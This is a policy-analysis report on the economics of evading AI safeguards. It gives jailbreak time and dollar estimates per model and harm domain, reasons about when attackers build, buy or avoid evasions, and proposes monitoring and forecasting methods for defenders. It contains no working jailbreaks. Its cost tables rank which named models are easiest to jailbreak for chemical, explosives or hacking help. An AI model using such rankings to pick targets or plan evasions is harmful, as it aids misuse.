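The UK AI Security Institute measures how much expert time it takes to get past a model's safeguards. In one comparison, its testers used a publicly known weakness to get past a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. With a model released six months later, they needed over seven hours and had to develop a new method. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, the labor cost rose from about $33 to over $1,400. That increase could stop a petty scammer, but it would matter little to a company.

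The time needed to evade safeguards also depends on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute's testers, led by Davies, later needed six hours to defeat the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In 1,700 hours of testing, no one found a universal method of evading Anthropic's newer filters.

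These times are for experts, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. They also leave out what an attacker would lose by getting caught. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes another of the institute's tests, in which the team sent a model thousands of automated prompts. A criminal who did the same could lose many accounts.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures cost in dollars instead. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and another 500 that an expert had chosen. They tried all of them on four companies' leading models, and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one subject. The cost of finding one is roughly

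cost = price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The researchers assume an attacker who tests each combination on eight requests and runs a full test of about 100 requests only if at least half of the eight succeed. The table gives their estimates for July 2026.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
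| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline figures are lower, at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI calculated them by dividing total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found, including near-copies. An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, so the table is the better guide for a forecast.

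An entry of $14,200 in the table means that none of the combinations worked. The researchers are 95 percent confident that finding a working combination by this method, if one exists, would cost at least that much. A skilled person using another method might spend much less. GPT-5.5 passed every FAR.AI test, although the institute's experts had earlier beaten its hacking safeguards in six hours. OpenAI updated those safeguards between the two tests, so the teams may have faced different defences. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that researchers have since found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol too.

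The estimates cover only what the AI company charges for the attempts. They leave out wages, lost accounts and the work of building FAR.AI's testing tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the estimates are not market prices. Including these items would raise the total, but skill can lower it by reducing the number of attempts needed. The expert's 500 combinations included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 among the 1,000 random ones. An analyst can trust the ranking of the models more than the dollar amounts.

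The best-defended models seem to be getting harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average, up from between two and three. Each extra try takes little effort but gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

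New models will not necessarily be harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also describes some evidence that getting around safeguards is taking fewer resources relative to building and maintaining them. Its examples mostly involve tampering with a model's training, though, which is a different problem from getting past a filter on someone else's model.

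### How long an evasion works

The useful life of a jailbreak is the hardest input to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, fix it and test again. The company also has a team on call around the clock for new findings on Astra. The documents describing this work don't give repair times.

The Fable 5 jailbreak provides little evidence of how fast Anthropic normally repairs a weakness. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak shortly after the model's launch, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*, but the export controls then ended access to the whole model.

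A repair date can also be a misleading sign of when an evasion stopped working. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Someone has to keep testing an evasion to find out when it stops working.

Providers could calculate useful life from their own records, as long as they included the evasions that still work. Suppose a provider knows of ten workarounds. It stopped six of them after an average of five days, and the other four still work after 30 days. The six repaired ones suggest a life of five days. If every workaround has the same chance of repair each day, a better estimate is

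(6 × 5 + 4 × 30) ÷ 6 = 25 days

This divides the total time all ten have worked by the number of repairs. Even 25 days may be too short, because the estimate leaves out workarounds the provider has never detected.

For the penalty, the analyst needs the attacker's own view of the risk. Where prosecution is unlikely, only the cost of a ban remains.

### Three worked forecasts

All the numbers in these examples are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, none of the three actors expects any punishment.

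| | Scammer | AI company copying a model | Hacking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly gain over the next-best option | $300 | $1 million | $1,000 |
| Cost of building an evasion | $2,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Useful life | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
| Total gain over that life | $300 | $1 million | $2,000 |
| Best response | Don't build, but buy a workaround for $50 | Build | Move to a rival model |

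The scammer would build an evasion only if it lasted nearly seven months, but would buy one for $50 if it lasted more than five days. The scammer would therefore not buy if the provider stopped workarounds in four days, but still would if the provider took three weeks. Buying also depends on there being a seller, who needs more than 40 customers at $50 each to profit after spending $2,000 to build the evasion.

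The AI company needs its evasion to last just over three days, assuming the gain arrives evenly through the month. A company that used many accounts at once could collect most of the answers it wanted on the first day, so even a repair that took two days would come too late.

The hacking group earns $20,000 a month with the best model and $19,000 with a rival whose safeguards don't get in its way. Evading the best model's safeguards would cost $5,000 and earn the group only $2,000 more over two months than using the rival, so it switches to the rival. If the rival's value fell below $17,500 a month, a drop of about 8 percent, the group would build the evasion instead. Because such a small drop changes the forecast, an analyst should check the rival company's plans before spending much time on the other inputs.

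The next table turns these answers into probabilities for what each actor will have done by June 30, 2027.

| Response | Scammer | AI company | Hacking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation: builds an evasion | 1% | 80% | 10% |
| Adaptation: buys one | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Displacement | 44% | 12% | 70% |
| Absorbing the cost | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Exit | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The analyst's 40 percent forecast for the scammer combines two estimates. The analyst doesn't know how long the scammer expects a $50 workaround to last, and gives equal weight to three days, two weeks and a month. Buying makes sense if the scammer expects two weeks or a month, which gives a two-thirds chance. The analyst also estimates a 60 percent chance that the scammer will find a working one for sale, and two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent.

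The other probabilities are judgements. Evasion pays the company ten times its cost, but the total probability of adaptation is only 85 percent because the analyst may have misjudged the company's alternatives. An outsider could easily have made the same mistake about the Chinese influence operations that chose ChatGPT.

### Attackers who count hours instead of money

Clymer and colleagues measure hours instead of income for lone attackers who want to cause mass harm. They model the attacker as a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

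Experts first estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long each is willing to work and how the chance of success grows with time. Testers then measure how many hours the safeguards add. In simplified form,

yearly risk = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The safeguards reduce the average chance of success. Anyone who would have needed t hours with an unprotected model now needs t hours plus the time to get past the safeguards, and some people will give up before then. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without its model to get the risk the model adds.

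As an invented example, suppose ten people a year make an attempt. Five will work for 200 hours, which with an unprotected model gives each a 1 percent chance of success. The other five will work for 1,000 hours and each have a 10 percent chance, so the expected total is 0.55 successes a year. If safeguards take 300 hours to defeat, the first five give up before they get any help. The other five have 700 hours left for their project, which might give each a 6 percent chance, and expected successes fall to 0.30 a year. Most of the remaining risk comes from people whom the safeguards slowed but did not stop.

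Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit because novices need a long time to finish a project. A developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore be in time. This result depends on the example's settings, and the researchers call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also note that it is hard to apply to harm that takes only a few requests or a few days.

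Two of the forecasting model's assumptions conflict with how attackers behave elsewhere. The first is that the number of attempts stays the same even after a jailbreak becomes public, whereas an easier attack will probably attract more people. The second is that attackers keep using the same assistant, but someone facing 300 hours of extra work on one assistant would probably try a less protected one first. The model can help forecast how many people give up or persist, but an analyst has to estimate separately how many will switch to another assistant.

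The expert estimates are also hard to check. Successful attacks of this kind are so rare that an expert could be wrong by a factor of ten for decades without anyone noticing. Experts could build a track record by also forecasting things that researchers can measure within months, such as how many hours a team of testers will need to defeat the next model's safeguards.

### Do open-weight models make evasion unnecessary?

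If a free model without working safeguards were as good as the best commercial one, misuse actors would gain nothing by evading the commercial model's safeguards and wouldn't invest in doing so. Some evidence suggests that open-weight models are close to meeting this condition. F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, scored the open-weight GLM-5.2 within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but gave it a low mark for security. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

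This argument is strong for scams, simple propaganda and routine programming, where most of the work is easy, but weaker for difficult tasks. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and later estimates for hacking are similar. During those months, an attacker who needs the newest abilities can get them only from a company with safeguards. The institute calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use the time to prepare.

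The lead also limits how long an evasion stays valuable. Suppose a new model is worth $1,500 a month more to an attacker than the best open model, and the advantage shrinks steadily to zero over six months. An evasion that worked from the first day to the last would bring in

$1,500 × 6 ÷ 2 = $4,500

A method of evasion that started working three months after launch would bring in $750 × 3 ÷ 2, or $1,125. If it costs $2,000 to build, the attacker should build it at launch or not at all. Attempts to evade safeguards should therefore peak soon after the release of a model with new abilities, then decline as open models catch up, even if the safeguards never change. Providers could check this prediction against their own records.

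Open models probably make evading safeguards unnecessary for most criminals most of the time. The exceptions are people with hard tasks and a reason to hurry, including some of the most dangerous attackers.

### Warning signs

Analysts need to update a forecast when attackers' circumstances change. Four measurements could reveal a change early, but analysts have to rule out an innocent explanation for each.

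| Sign | What it may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts on resold access shrink | Bans are making accounts scarce | Sellers have stopped substituting weaker models |
| More workarounds for sale, at lower prices | Evasion has become cheap enough for small attackers | Sellers are cheating their customers |
| Blocked users switch to a weaker model | Attackers are settling for their next-best option | Honest users are avoiding false alarms |
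| Banned users return sooner | Replacement accounts are cheap and ready | The provider has become better at recognising them |

Jailbreaks for sale may be the most useful sign, because their price is direct evidence of the cost of evasion. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. The developer can then test whether the jailbreak works and fix the weakness it exploits. Buying also adds demand, so a developer that paid too much could encourage more people to produce jailbreaks.

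Providers can already see some traffic move to weaker models. OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as earlier ones did, and users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI could count how many suspicious users do so, how many keep rewording their request and how many leave. If rewording suddenly dropped but no more users switched models or left, someone might have found a method that worked.

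### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 2.

Suppose the scammer moves to an open model. The forecast gave displacement 44 percent, adaptation 41 percent, absorbing the cost 5 percent and exit 10 percent, so the score is

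0.56² + 0.41² + 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.49

An analyst with no information, who assigned each response a probability of 25 percent, would have scored 0.75. One who assigned 90 percent to adaptation and 10 percent to displacement would have scored 1.62.

A single provider often can't tell whether a user who disappears has moved elsewhere (displacement) or quit (exit). Unless another company or the police can supply the answer, the analyst should combine the two into one outcome, "left", because scores based on guesses would be meaningless.

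Forecasts about groups are easier to check than forecasts about one person. An analyst could predict what share of the accounts that a filter blocks in March will get a forbidden answer by the end of June, and investigators could then examine a random sample of those accounts. The sample should be random because choosing the most interesting cases would bring back the bias of the published reports. The forecasts should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that each response will be as common as it was last quarter.

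A good forecast may also prevent the outcome it predicts. If an analyst predicts that a company will build a way around the safeguards and the provider responds by repairing weaknesses within a day, the company may give up. The analyst should therefore state the forecast's assumptions about the defence, for example that repairs take about three weeks. If the provider then changes its behaviour, the analyst can set that forecast aside instead of counting it as an error.

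### Is there a chokepoint?

The spam sellers' banks were few, slow to replace and open to pressure from Visa. Most of what AI attackers buy, such as phone numbers, stolen keys and resold access, is easier to replace. Even the expensive hardware that large open-weight models need can be rented by the hour.

The best candidate is access to the leading models. Only a few companies make them, and nobody can quickly build a substitute. But an attacker can go to whichever company has the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker willing to use any of the four models could get hacking help from Grok 4.5 for $206. If Grok's developer matched the best safeguards, the price would rise only to $581, because Gemini 3.1 Pro would then be the cheapest. The price would pass $14,200 only if both developers improved their safeguards. In biology, the price was already above that level for all four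 models.

FAR.AI has published a minimum standard that consists entirely of defences some companies already use. Visa could fine a bank that ignored its rules, but no organisation has that kind of power over every AI developer. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, which would give companies that want those contracts a reason to comply.

Even if every company cooperated, the chokepoint would last only until an open-weight model caught up. If open-weight models stayed as far behind as they are now, defenders would have several months after each new ability appeared. Software companies could use that time to fix the flaws that a new model can find, leaving attackers fewer targets when an open-weight model gained the same ability.
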